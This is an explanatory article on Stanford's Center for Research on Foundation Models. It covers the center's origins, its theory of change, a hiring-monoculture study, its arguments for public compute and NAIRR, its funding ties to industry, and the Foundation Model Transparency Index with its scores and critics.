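# Stanford CRFM's theory of change: academic independence, transparency and openness

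## What CRFM is and how its emphasis has changed since 2021

The Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) at Stanford University studies, builds and evaluates the large AI models behind chatbots, image generators and coding assistants. It belongs to the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which launched it on August 18, 2021. The launch announcement, *Introducing the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM)* (2021), reported more than 175 researchers from over ten departments and named Percy Liang, an associate professor of computer science, as director. Liang still holds that post in 2026. Rishi Bommasani, whose name also recurs in the center's work, led the writing of its founding report with Liang. By 2024 Bommasani was CRFM's "Society Lead", according to a conference biography on Sched, while finishing a doctorate under Liang and the computational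 linguist Dan Jurafsky.

The center grew out of a narrower idea, which was to train a GPT-3 at Stanford. Liang told a Stanford colleague, Chris Potts, in the CS224U Podcast's *Podcast episode* (2022) that it started with a quick conversation with the computer scientist Chris Ré. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had impressed Liang because it could take on new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, which nobody had trained it to do. "I would not have started a center based on BERT," Liang said, referring to Google's influential 2018 language model. Fei-Fei Li, Chris Manning and others at HAI joined the discussion, and the group decided that copying GPT-3 would be impressive but not "the full story". Liang spent the spring of 2021 talking to people around the university. Those who shaped the center from outside computer science included the political philosopher Rob Reich, the economist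 Erik Brynjolfsson, the law professor Dan Ho and Russ Altman, who works in biomedicine.

### Foundation models and homogenization

CRFM coined the term "foundation model". *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) defined it as any model trained on broad data that can be adapted to a wide range of downstream tasks. The training is generally self-supervised, meaning that the training tasks are generated automatically from unlabeled data. For instance, the model may have to predict a hidden word in a sentence. Adaptation may mean further training on a narrower task, or just a written instruction. Large language models are the best-known foundation models, but the term also covers models of images, speech, proteins and molecules.

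Homogenization is the reuse of a few models across many applications, so that one model's flaws spread to all of them. Bommasani and colleagues described it as the latest step in a thirty-year trend. From the 1990s, machine learning let many applications share one general learning algorithm. After about 2010, deep learning let them share a network architecture as well. With foundation models, they began to share the trained model itself. By 2021, almost all leading language systems were adapted from BERT or one of a few similar models.

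When a developer makes a shared model more accurate or less biased, everything built on it improves. This matters most in fields such as medicine and law, where task-specific data are scarce. Defects spread in the same way. The risk is greater for models whose abilities emerge from training instead of from a design, because their developers cannot list in advance what the models will do or where they will fail. "On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" (2021) calls aggressive homogenization under those conditions "risky business".

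The sharing of models across applications gave CRFM its reason to exist. When thousands of applications share one model, a bad decision about its training data affects the users of all of them, rather than the users of a single application. In 2021, the people making these decisions nearly always worked for a company. *Reflections on Foundation Models* (Bommasani and Liang, 2021) called this trajectory "not inevitable" and said that concerted action in the formative years could still affect who controlled the technology.

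The name "foundation models" drew objections at once. Tech Brew's *At Stanford’s “foundation models” workshop, large language model debate resurfaces* (2021) reported that some AI experts thought the word "foundation" promoted the models by suggesting something solid that everyone ought to build on. Critics also worried that a new label might separate the models from existing criticism of large language models' harms. Research on those harms was already contentious, and Google had fired Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, after a dispute over a paper on the subject.

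Bommasani and Liang conceded the second risk and disputed the first. The center had spent several weeks choosing the name, with a tournament between candidates that included "base model", "platform model" and "pluripotent model". They said "foundation" won because a foundation is unfinished and useless until someone builds on it. They avoided "foundational" because it would have implied that the models supply the basic principles of AI. Bommasani and Liang also pointed out that foundations can be shaky. In their view, the name gives old criticisms of language models more weight, because a flaw in a foundation affects whatever is built on it.

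That defense of the word "foundation" is fair but incomplete. In the 2021 report, Bommasani and colleagues also chose the word for its connotations of stability, safety and security, yet admitted on the same page that they could not say whether the existing foundations were trustworthy. The critics therefore had reason to notice that the name partly expressed a hope about the models.

### From mission statements to a theory of change

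A theory of change is an organization's account of how its work is supposed to produce the results it wants. CRFM's mission statements of 2021, 2023 and 2026 do not use the phrase. They list aims and fields of study but mostly don't explain how CRFM's work would achieve those aims, so a reader has to piece that together from the founding report and Liang's interviews.

CRFM's reasoning is roughly that a few models will underlie much software, and that companies with commercial motives will build most of them. It holds that university researchers, who have other motives and a wider range of disciplines, can measure the models, make tools that let more people build and criticize them, and press companies to disclose what outsiders cannot see. Better information would then help customers, developers and governments make better decisions, and common norms would replace the rules that each company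 writes for itself. These last steps depend on companies and governments choosing to respond, because a university center cannot force anyone to take them.

Stanford CRFM's mission statements only partly support the view that the center has moved away from making models more capable and toward studying their social effects and advising governments. In 2021 Stanford HAI said the center aimed at "fundamental advances in the study, development, and deployment of foundation models", and CRFM's website has the same words in 2026. *Year in Review 2022* (Wornow, Bhaskhar and colleagues, February 2023) gave the mission as understanding and improving the models "from both a technical and societal perspective". A month later Liang said in a No Priors interview, *what is the role of academia in the age of scaling AI?*, that the main mission was to increase "transparency and accessibility". Because the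 two 2023 statements were only a month apart, the difference between them probably reflects the occasion more than a change of plan.

The lists of activities beneath these statements changed more. The 2021 launch text listed three areas: the underlying technology, its applications and its implications for society. The 2022 review also had three, which it called technical advances, applications and social responsibility. The 2026 site has a fourth, AI policy, which Stanford CRFM describes as helping governments formulate and implement "evidence-driven policy across multiple jurisdictions". This was a significant change, because the center had no separate policy area in 2022. When Potts suggested that year that the center might one day need lobbyists in Washington, Liang told the CS224U Podcast that such work was "definitely outside the scope of what I signed up to do", although lobbying governments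 is different from advising them.

CRFM has addressed social questions from the start. Its founding report has 26 chapters: six on capabilities, three on applications, eleven on technology and six on society. The society chapters cover inequity, misuse, the environment, law, economics and the ethics of scale, and they run to about 32 pages, as much as the capabilities chapters. Of the technology chapters, one covers security and privacy and another covers AI safety.

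What the center then produced leaned toward the technical side, at least early on. By a rough count, Wornow and colleagues described 35 pieces of work from 2022 under technical advances, 19 under applications and nine under social responsibility, with a few appearing twice. The main projects overlap in time:

| Year | Project | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | FlashAttention, a method that trained the language model GPT-2 about three times faster | Training tool |
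| 2022 | BioMedLM, a 2.7-billion-parameter model for medical questions, built with the company MosaicML | Domain model |
| 2022 | HELM, a common set of tests for 30 language models | Evaluation |
| 2022 | Articles calling for community norms on releasing models | Policy |
| 2023 | Levanter, open code for training models reproducibly | Training tool |
| 2023 onward | Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates companies on disclosure | Company scorecard |
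| 2025 | An article in *Science* on evidence-based AI policy, with Bommasani as first author | Policy advice |
| Active in 2026 | Marin, a community that develops models in the open | Model building |

By the end of 2022 the center was already producing training tools, domain models, evaluations and articles on policy. It kept building models as its policy work grew. *Levanter* (Hall, Zhou and Liang, 2023) released trained models along with its code, some with new architectures, in the same year that the center began to score companies. The center kept its technical program and added scorecards and government advice to it. It did give up the idea that reproducing GPT-3 would be enough, but that was before it opened.

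### Testing the worry about homogenization

In 2021 the harm from homogenization was mostly a prediction. The following year Bommasani, Liang and three co-authors examined it theoretically, asking whether shared algorithms would lead to the same person being rejected everywhere. In May 2026, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) used real decisions to answer that question, examining a company whose software screens job applicants for many employers. Bommasani shared first authorship with Sarah Bana of Chapman University and Kathleen Creel of Northeastern University, and the other authors were Jurafsky and Liang.

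The company, pymetrics, gave the team records of 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made between December 2018 and December 2022, for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Pymetrics had no right to edit or veto the research. Applicants play 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees play from how random people in its database do. The model scores each applicant between 0 and 1, and anyone below 0.5 gets a "do not recommend" rating, which in practice usually ends the application. 41.8 percent of applications received this rating.

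The researchers first looked at race. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a hiring procedure deserves scrutiny if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's and the gap is statistically significant. Across all positions together, pymetrics passed, because its models recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.9. But the law applies to each job separately, and when the researchers tested each position, 10.6 percent failed for Black applicants and 5.3 percent for Asian applicants. These positions were popular, drawing 26 percent of Black candidates' applications and 15 percent of Asian candidates'. If the models had recommended both groups for these positions at the rate of the most successful group, about 11,500 more applications from Black candidates and 29,300 more from Asian candidates would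 have gone forward. The true figures may be higher, since most applicants did not report their race.

The second analysis bears directly on homogenization. If employers decide independently, the chance of getting no recommendation from *k* positions is the product of their separate rejection rates:

(1 − *s*₁) × (1 − *s*₂) × … × (1 − *s*ₖ)

where *s* is the share of applicants that each position recommends. At the average rejection rate, about 3 percent of people who apply to four positions would get nothing. In the data, 10 percent did. Among those who applied to ten, 4 percent got nothing. The team's own baseline uses each position's actual rate instead of the average, and the observed figure exceeded it at every number of applications.

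The reason is usually that different models assessed an applicant using the same input. Pymetrics keeps a person's game results for 330 days and reuses them, so a series of apparently separate evaluations can all rest on one session of games. Identical models were a less common reason because, although the team found 42 that served more than one employer, few applicants were assessed by the same one twice.

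To measure the effect on applicants, the researchers asked pymetrics to run a random sample of 1,000 applicants through its other models, and obtained results for 939 people on 495 models. At least 52 models recommended each person. To approximate the jobs an applicant might plausibly want, the researchers then included only models linked by shared applicants to the ones that applicant had actually faced. An applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of getting no recommendations below 0.1 percent, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. In this sample, the shared vendor made the search much longer but did not shut anyone out permanently.

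For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment in which the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms. Bommasani and colleagues found that blanket rejection there was about as common as independent decisions would predict, and they take the contrast as a sign that the excess may come from centralized screening. The comparison is weakened by the fact that Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and several employers that shared no software might still reject the same weak candidate. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicant quality, and they acknowledge that this limits the finding on homogenization, though not the one on race.

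The models in the study are small classifiers that use game scores as input and come from a single vendor, not foundation models. The results may not carry over to software that reads résumés, let alone to a language model that many vendors build on. The study does establish that decisions from one supplier can be correlated even when each customer has its own model, as the 2021 report anticipated for applications adapted from a common base.

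The paper closes with advice to governments, as much of CRFM's recent work does. It recommends that regulators measure racial disparities position by position and monitor both blanket rejection and how far employers depend on the same vendors. It also recommends that legislators consider requiring hiring vendors to give researchers access. Pymetrics had opened its records voluntarily, but according to the paper, findings like these may discourage other companies from doing so.

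## Why CRFM wants universities and public compute as a counterweight to industry

The hiring study went ahead because one company agreed to open its records. CRFM's founding report had proposed that universities help build foundation models and that government pay for the computing power, which would depend less on companies' goodwill. The report argues for this in a few pages of its introduction. More than 100 people worked on the report, and Bommasani and colleagues noted that not every author held every view in it.

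### The argument of 2021

CRFM's argument starts from a lack of professional norms. In 2021 researchers had not agreed on when a model was safe to release or how to respond to misconduct in research methods. Someone would have to settle such matters, and "On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" asked, "who will determine this future?" At the time, a small group of companies was determining it. Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Huawei and startups such as OpenAI built almost all foundation models, and the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI was the notable exception.

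One of the two reasons Bommasani and colleagues gave for involving universities was their range of expertise. They argued that audits of a finished system come too late, because engineers have already fixed its design and managers have already decided how to deploy it. Lawyers, economists and ethicists should therefore take part during development, and universities bring together the widest set of disciplines. They also wanted academics to help work out which practices, from data collection to deployment, should be prohibited.

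Companies can also hire ethicists, as Google did with Timnit Gebru before dismissing her, so the argument also depends on incentives. Bommasani and colleagues accepted that profit often pushes companies toward more accurate, reliable and efficient models. But they compared the technology industry to drug companies, which have little reason to spend heavily on malaria treatments because the people who need them are poor. Companies can also ignore harms that fall on others, such as lost jobs, pollution from data centers or damage to the public information that democracy needs. No single company gains much by creating an open system that many outsiders can help develop. Universities, by contrast, exist to produce knowledge and public goods.

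That contrast is somewhat oversimplified, because professors have career incentives too. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research*, warn that faculty who need grants for promotion may study what is fundable instead of what they consider most important. The argument still holds, because it only requires that universities' motives differ from companies', but whoever funds the universities will influence what they study.

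Deep learning made AI research more open during the 2010s, as free software and published datasets let people reproduce each other's work. Foundation models began to reverse this. OpenAI let a limited pool of people use GPT-3 through an online service but never released the model. It also withheld the training data for GPT-2. Google released BERT, but most researchers could not afford to train a model like it.

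Bommasani and colleagues argue that academics can study some questions with small models, but not all. When large and small models differ only in degree, researchers can extrapolate from the small ones using scaling laws, which describe how performance improves with size, data and computing power. Scaling laws don't help with abilities that are absent below a certain size, where "scale is needed to even ask the right questions". The main example was GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from its prompt.

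It also isn't enough to study models that companies have released. A researcher can find a bias in BERT that way, but can't necessarily learn how to design a model without it. That may take a different architecture or training objective, and testing one requires training a new model. Bommasani and colleagues thought socially responsible models might look quite different from those of 2021, and that finding them would demand "intense experimentation at scale".

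They proposed public infrastructure as a remedy. They pointed to the Hubble Space Telescope and the Large Hadron Collider, where heavy public investment led to discoveries that would otherwise have been impossible. They also considered volunteer computing, in which people lend their own machines to a project such as Folding@home, which simulates proteins. Training a large model this way is harder than simulating proteins because the machines must exchange a lot of data over slow connections.

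The passage's forecast that even startups would struggle to compete with the largest technology companies turned out badly. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) noted that OpenAI was by then the most valuable private company in the world. The forecast for universities was more accurate.

### What academics can do with the computers they have

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 650 notable models. Among those in the top quarter for computing power relative to others of their time, the share produced by academic labs fell from about 65 percent in the early 2010s to about 10 percent in the early 2020s. Of 23 models from 2022 with more than a billion parameters, industry labs produced 16 on their own and academic institutions produced one on their own. The gap has probably widened since. Allen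 and Taufer report that industry made nearly 90 percent of notable models in 2024, and that the research group Epoch AI found none from academia.

Individual academic researchers have very little computing power. Allen and Taufer cite a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers in which a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time. GPUs are the chips that train and run AI models, and companies train their largest models on many thousands of them. Few respondents could rent more, because 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing.

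Money for chips alone would not close the gap. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that large clusters need dedicated engineers to spread the work across machines and recover from hardware failures. Few universities employ such engineers, and doctoral students usually work alone or in small teams.

By 2023 Liang was describing a narrower role for universities. When Liang was in graduate school, academics were trying to make systems work at all. "Computer vision wasn't working" and neither was question answering, Liang told No Priors. Companies with enough data and computing power could now "blast through a lot of barriers", so Liang thought academics should work where they had an advantage. Much of their role had become understanding how training data and architecture affect a model's behavior, what training objective to use, and how models affect the economy, copyright and public debate.

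This argument is more modest than the 2021 one and in some tension with it. Researchers can answer many questions about existing models with modest hardware, but testing whether a differently designed model would be better still requires training it. CRFM continues to do this second kind of work through its Marin project, which trains models on donated chips.

The publication record fits Liang's description. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers papers on foundation models from eight leading AI conferences between 2022 and 2024. Academics were the senior authors of 4,851 papers and industry researchers of 1,425. The median accepted paper used four GPUs. About 49 percent of the papers dealt with running models, 36 percent with adapting trained ones, and only 13 percent with the initial training, where projects used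 significantly more GPUs. Researchers most often used Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone can download.

Universities can evidently contribute a lot without huge clusters. Hao and colleagues found that the number of GPUs was only modestly correlated with citations, while total computing power, which also reflects chip speed, had a stronger link. Neither correlation isolates the effect of hardware, because well-equipped institutions tend to have better-known researchers. Also, only about one paper in six reported how many GPUs it used, and in a check against authors' own reports, 46 percent said they had used more than their papers stated.

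The study also can't show CRFM which experiments nobody attempted for lack of computing power, because conference papers only describe experiments that people were able to run. The median paper used about as many GPUs as the typical academic had, probably in part because researchers choose projects to fit their machines. Academics also relied heavily on Llama, which left them dependent on Meta's decision to release it.

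### From the National Research Cloud to NAIRR

Before CRFM opened, its parent institute, HAI, was already campaigning for public compute in the form of a "National Research Cloud" and had published a joint letter supporting it. In April 2021, Foster, Lopresti and colleagues cited that letter in *A National Discovery Cloud* when they described advocates who wanted AI supercomputers so that academics could "out-innovate the likes of Facebook and Google". Foster and colleagues agreed that academics needed better access, but thought research required much more than "big computations by a few", including shared datasets, software and training.

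Four months later, CRFM's founding report called HAI's initiative "a step in this direction", meaning toward a Hubble-like facility for AI, but gave no budget or design. HAI ran the political campaign, while the report gave reasons why foundation models in particular made public compute necessary. As Foster and colleagues described it, the campaign stressed competing with companies at innovation, whereas the report, by Bommasani and colleagues, put more weight on neglected needs and social harms.

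The federal version of the idea is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers shared computing power, data and models. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) leads it and launched a pilot in January 2024. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot served about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states in its first two and a half years. NSF counts more than 25 private-sector partners.

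The pilot's wide geographic reach doesn't show how evenly researchers share the resource. Allen and Taufer give figures for national computing resources from 2014 to 2023, before the pilot began. Researchers at R1 universities, the top tier for research activity, made up about 71 percent of users and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. The pattern could recur with NAIRR, since institutions with experienced support staff find it easier to apply for and use such machines.

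On September 1, 2026, NSF announced an operations center to turn the pilot into a lasting service. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, on an award of $35 million over five years. The money pays for coordination, a national portal and user support. It does not pay for research or for buying infrastructure, according to *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, GrantExec's summary of NSF's call for proposals. A separate NSF program will spend $100 million on regional computing hubs, beginning with ten, according to *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026). These sums are useful to a typical academic but far below the billions that governments spent on Hubble and the Large Hadron Collider.

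Congress has still not established NAIRR in law. In June 2026 the House science committee voted 29 to 0 for the CREATE AI Act, which would do so, according to a record from House Science Committee Republicans. But *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. A Senate bill would have NSF set up the resource within a year of enactment, according to CongressDocket. Roll Call (2026) reported that two House members, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, were also drafting a broader bill that would combine NAIRR's authorization with preemption of many state AI laws. Preemption is much more contentious than authorizing NAIRR.

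NSF's budget is also uncertain. It received $8.75 billion for fiscal 2026. For 2027, the White House asked for about $4 billion and a House subcommittee recommended $7 billion, according to FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) still had its version in draft on November 12, six weeks into the fiscal year. AIP's *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026) reported that NSF's leadership was in doubt.

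NAIRR's purpose has also become broader than the one CRFM had in mind. Bruch lists its goals as faster AI research and AI-assisted discovery, a trained workforce, greater use of public and private resources, and progress on "AI interpretability, security and trust". Only the last has much to do with checking what companies build. A biologist's protein research on NAIRR is valuable but does little to balance the power of Google or OpenAI. Besiroglu and colleagues recommended prioritizing research that industry is likely to neglect, including safety, scrutiny of large models, and tools for neglected diseases. Those priorities fit the 2021 argument better than a general science service does.

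### Could public compute strengthen the companies?

In 2021 the research organizations AI Now and Data & Society objected that a national research resource could enrich the companies it was meant to counterbalance. If the government rents computing power for academics, much of the money may go to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Besiroglu and colleagues observe that many leading AI groups belong to companies that are also leading cloud providers.

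Foster and colleagues described a range of ways to provide public compute, from publicly funded centers with their own machines to contracts with commercial clouds. Commercial clouds are efficient because their owners have already invested billions, but those owners may have to forbid experiments on the underlying hardware and system software to keep their platforms secure, which would shut out some computer scientists.

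NAIRR combines public computing with capacity supplied by companies. The Texas center leads an NSF computing facility that will serve NAIRR users. UC San Diego's *San Diego Supercomputer Center Receives NSF Grant to Enable AI Research* describes a federal grant for helping NAIRR researchers use NVIDIA's cloud platform. The grant pays university staff, not NVIDIA, but researchers still learn to work on NVIDIA's system.

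CRFM's own analogies point toward public ownership, since Hubble, for example, is publicly owned. But the founding report never made public ownership a condition, and without that condition the objection has force. Even a researcher with a donated cloud account depends on the donor to renew it.

### CRFM's own ties to industry

The same concern applies to CRFM itself. An undated CRFM page lists Google, the McGovern Foundation, Schmidt Futures and HAI as supporters. It thanks OpenAI, Anthropic, AI21 Labs, Cohere, Aleph Alpha and Microsoft for credits that let researchers use their models for free. Google, Microsoft and Together gave computing power. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and AI21 Labs are also among the six companies that the Foundation Model Transparency Index has graded in every edition.

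Liang also co-founded Together AI, which sells computing power for training and running open models. The index does not grade Together, but CRFM argues for open models, and Together stands to gain if they spread. Kevin Klyman, a lead author of the 2025 index, took a job at Google, one of the companies being assessed, in October 2025. Wan and colleagues disclosed this in a footnote. The team had finalized all scores before Klyman started the job, Klyman took no further part in the project, and Bommasani independently reviewed Klyman's contributions.

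There is no clear sign that donors received lenient grades. Among the donors, OpenAI lost 14 points out of 100 between 2024 and 2025, Google lost six and Anthropic lost five. Amazon and Meta, which the supporters page doesn't mention, lost two and 29 points respectively. With so few companies, these numbers can't rule out a small bias. They also don't measure a subtler risk, that researchers may avoid projects that would upset a donor.

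Bommasani and colleagues wrote in the founding report that academia and industry "need to collaborate", and they never promised complete separation. They claimed only that universities have different incentives and a wider range of disciplines. The donations also illustrate their complaint about resources, because researchers with no cloud budget will accept free credits. Public funding could replace Google's money and chips, but it could not fully replace the model credits, because outsiders can use a closed model only through services that its owner controls. Government could pay for that access, but the owner could still refuse it.

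### Do outside checks need universities?

In autumn 2026 two leading companies gave access to outside evaluators, none of which were universities. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the startup Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

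Academics mostly get a different kind of access. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, studied ten programs that offer researchers AI credits, accounts or computing power, six of them run by AI companies. Seven reported nothing about whether recipients used what they received or what came of it. Lavinda also followed one award of 25 accounts at a US university. Eighteen days after Lavinda asked the university for permission to use them, the only response was an automatic ticket. This is a single case, reported by the researcher involved, but it suggests that universities can be slow to approve access a company has already granted. HAI runs one of the ten programs and gives out credits for Google's cloud.

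These agreements weaken the claim that scrutiny depends on universities. In the 2021 report, Bommasani and colleagues called for outside expertise to be involved before the important decisions are made. The agreements meet that demand better than most academic research does, because an evaluator inside a company is better placed to contribute that early than a professor testing a released model.

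The case for universities is stronger on subjects outside these evaluators' specialties. METR and Apollo Research concentrate on dangerous abilities and behavior, and Goodfire on how models work internally. The hiring study needed knowledge of employment law and labor economics, and records from many employers, which an evaluator inside one AI company would be unlikely to have. Besiroglu and colleagues recommended both public compute for academics and third-party audits of companies, which makes more sense than treating one as a substitute for the other.

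## Why CRFM measures what AI companies disclose

Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI see documents that the public can't. CRFM has concentrated on getting companies to publish more, such as the sources of their training data and what they know about how people use their models.

### The argument for disclosure

CRFM's case for measuring disclosure begins with companies' incentives. Wan and colleagues describe transparency about AI companies as "an essential public good". In economics, a public good is something everyone can benefit from at once, whether or not they paid for it, and markets usually supply too little of it. Researchers, customers and rivals all benefit if a company publishes the sources of its training data, but only that company risks a copyright lawsuit.

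Companies' own explanations fit this account. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) reported that developers cited legal exposure and trade secrets as reasons for not disclosing information. Some developers didn't have the information, and large companies had to consult lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives before releasing any. The following year, Anthropic cited competitive advantage and intellectual property as its reason for not disclosing information on 27 of the Index's 100 indicators.

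CRFM measures disclosure to try to change these incentives. Any company can call itself transparent, because the word is vague. A list of yes-or-no questions makes the claim testable, and a score makes companies easy to compare. In Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani hoped the comparison would "motivate them to improve their transparency". Bommasani and colleagues also expected scores to give companies concrete targets and to help employees who already wanted to publish more. The scores can also work indirectly, because journalists, lawmakers, customers and investors can use them to pressure companies.

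*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) uses the history of social media to explain why disclosure is urgent. It argues that platforms disclosed little about how they moderated posts and shared user data, and that this secrecy contributed to the massacres of Rohingya people in Myanmar and to the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal. Platforms began publishing regular reports only later, and the European Union eventually made some reporting compulsory.

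In June 2023, researchers from CRFM and Princeton University took this warning to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency that was collecting views on AI accountability. In their submission, which Stanford HAI (2023) published, they wrote that without action on foundation models the country would repeat "the avoidable errors of the past". They wanted the government to track which products depend on which models, as car-safety regulators trace a faulty batch of brakes. They also asked for public evaluations and for research on safeguards for open models. The researchers signed as individuals, not on behalf of Stanford.

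For public evaluations, they pointed to HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which CRFM had released in 2022. Liang, Bommasani, Lee and colleagues had found that developers tested the average language model on only 17.9 percent of HELM's core scenarios, such as answering questions or summarizing documents, and that some prominent models had no test in common. CRFM raised the average to 96 percent by running 30 models under the same conditions, and it measured fairness, toxicity and efficiency as well as accuracy. Those models are long out of date, but CRFM reused the method of putting the same questions to everyone and publishing the answers.

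### How the Index works

The Foundation Model Transparency Index applies that method to companies. Researchers from Stanford, Princeton and MIT published the first edition in October 2023. It has 100 indicators, and a company earns one point for each one it satisfies.

The indicators fall into three domains. In the first two editions, 32 "upstream" indicators covered what goes into a model, including data, labor, computing power and energy. One was whether the developer discloses the wages of the people who prepare its training data. Another 33 "model" indicators covered the model's basic properties, abilities, risks and safeguards. The remaining 35 "downstream" indicators covered distribution, rules for users and effects on society, such as how many people use the model and in which countries.

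The team chooses companies for their influence and variety, and judges each by its flagship model. In 2023 it searched for public documents. In 2024 it scored only companies that agreed to submit a report on all 100 indicators. This approach followed *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024), which built on the Index to propose standard company reporting. In 2025 seven companies submitted reports, and the team compiled reports on six others, using an AI agent to help find documents.

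Two researchers score each indicator independently and settle disagreements by discussion. They agreed on about 85 percent of scores in the first two editions and 89 percent in the third. Each company then sees its draft scores and can dispute them or disclose more. In 2025 this stage raised scores by an average of 9.7 points, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli startup, gained 19 points. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend considerably on how much effort a company puts into this process.

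| Edition | Companies | Mean | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Meta, 54 | Amazon, 12 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow (jointly), 85 | Adept, 33 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | IBM, 95 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 |

As of July 2026, the latest edition on the Index's website was Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published Wan and colleagues' work in 2026, but the paper's scores are from 2025.

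The 2024 edition is the best evidence that the Index can affect companies directly. On average, companies released new information on 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to the mean score. The startup Writer, for example, revealed that it had trained its model on 1,024 chips for 74 days, emitting the equivalent of 207 tonnes of carbon dioxide. OpenAI's only new disclosure was about detecting AI-generated content, and its score rose by one point.

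Some of the improvement was less impressive than it looked. The average score for disclosure about data workers rose from 17 to 50 percent, largely because more of the companies in the sample said they used no outside data labor. Of the 14 entrants, only the group behind the coding model StarCoder earned points for disclosing who created its training data or the data's copyright status.

### How much of the 2025 fall was real?

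The mean fell by 17 points in 2025, but the list of companies had changed. Five of the 14 from 2024 dropped out, and four newcomers joined: DeepSeek with 32 points, Alibaba with 26, and xAI and Midjourney with 14 each. The published scores allow a rough division of the fall:

| Group | Mean | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 companies in 2024 | 57.9 | |
| The nine that returned, 2024 scores | 55.3 | −2.6 |
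| The same nine, 2025 scores | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| All 13 companies in 2025 | 40.7 | −8.5 |

About half of the fall came from the four newcomers. Another 15 percent came from the loss of five companies that had scored better than average, and the remaining 35 percent or so came from lower scores at the nine companies in both editions.

Of the nine returning companies, IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16. The other seven lost 102 points between them, including 66 by Mistral and Meta. The median score fell from 55 to 41. It represents a typical returning company better than the mean, which the gains at IBM and Writer pull up.

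Even this comparison is uncertain, because the team rewrote the test. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team made the other 36 by modifying, splitting or merging old ones. Many indicators also became stricter, so a company could have published as much as before and still lost points. In earlier editions, for example, a company could earn a point for describing a model's abilities in terms as broad as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to improve.

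The source of the evidence also changed. All nine returning companies wrote their own reports in 2024, but the team had to compile the 2025 reports for Anthropic and Mistral. In the 2025 edition, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the others averaged 25. The gap was much narrower on six indicators that depend on something already public, such as a change log or terms of use. On those, the two groups averaged 4.6 and 3.5 points out of six. Some of the low scores therefore probably reflect unanswered questions as well as unusual secrecy.

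Still, some companies did withdraw information. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 and named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped publishing its training data size, energy use and carbon emissions. Mistral's flagship model went from open to closed weights. The typical returning company probably became less transparent, but the headline figure of 17 points greatly overstates the change.

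In 2023, developers who released their models' weights earned 53 percent of the upstream points, while closed developers earned 9 percent. In 2025, the five open-weight developers' scores varied widely. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models were the best known, averaged 30, below the average of 35 for the eight closed developers. A developer can release a model's weights, which lets outsiders examine the model, without disclosing what data went into it.

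### Does the Index measure the right thing?

Within days of the first edition, *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert, Gyges and colleagues, 2023) argued that the Index measured how well a company documented a commercial product, not how transparent it was. The post appeared on the blog of EleutherAI, a research group that develops open language models. Researchers usually call a model transparent when they can inspect its weights and data, yet those were worth only three points out of 100. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, earned half the points for methods and basic information, although OpenAI had refused to reveal its size, architecture or training method.

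The critics' main example was BLOOM-Z, a model from an open research collaboration. It lost points for not reporting things like the number of people affected, which nobody can track once a model is free to download. EleutherAI said the scorers also overlooked information in the project's papers. The critics calculated that BLOOM-Z deserved 85 points instead of 53. They disclosed that they had an interest in the result, because they had worked on the model or belonged to institutions that had.

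They also predicted that companies would game the Index. A firm could hire people to write a document for each indicator without revealing anything useful, which would favor large companies.

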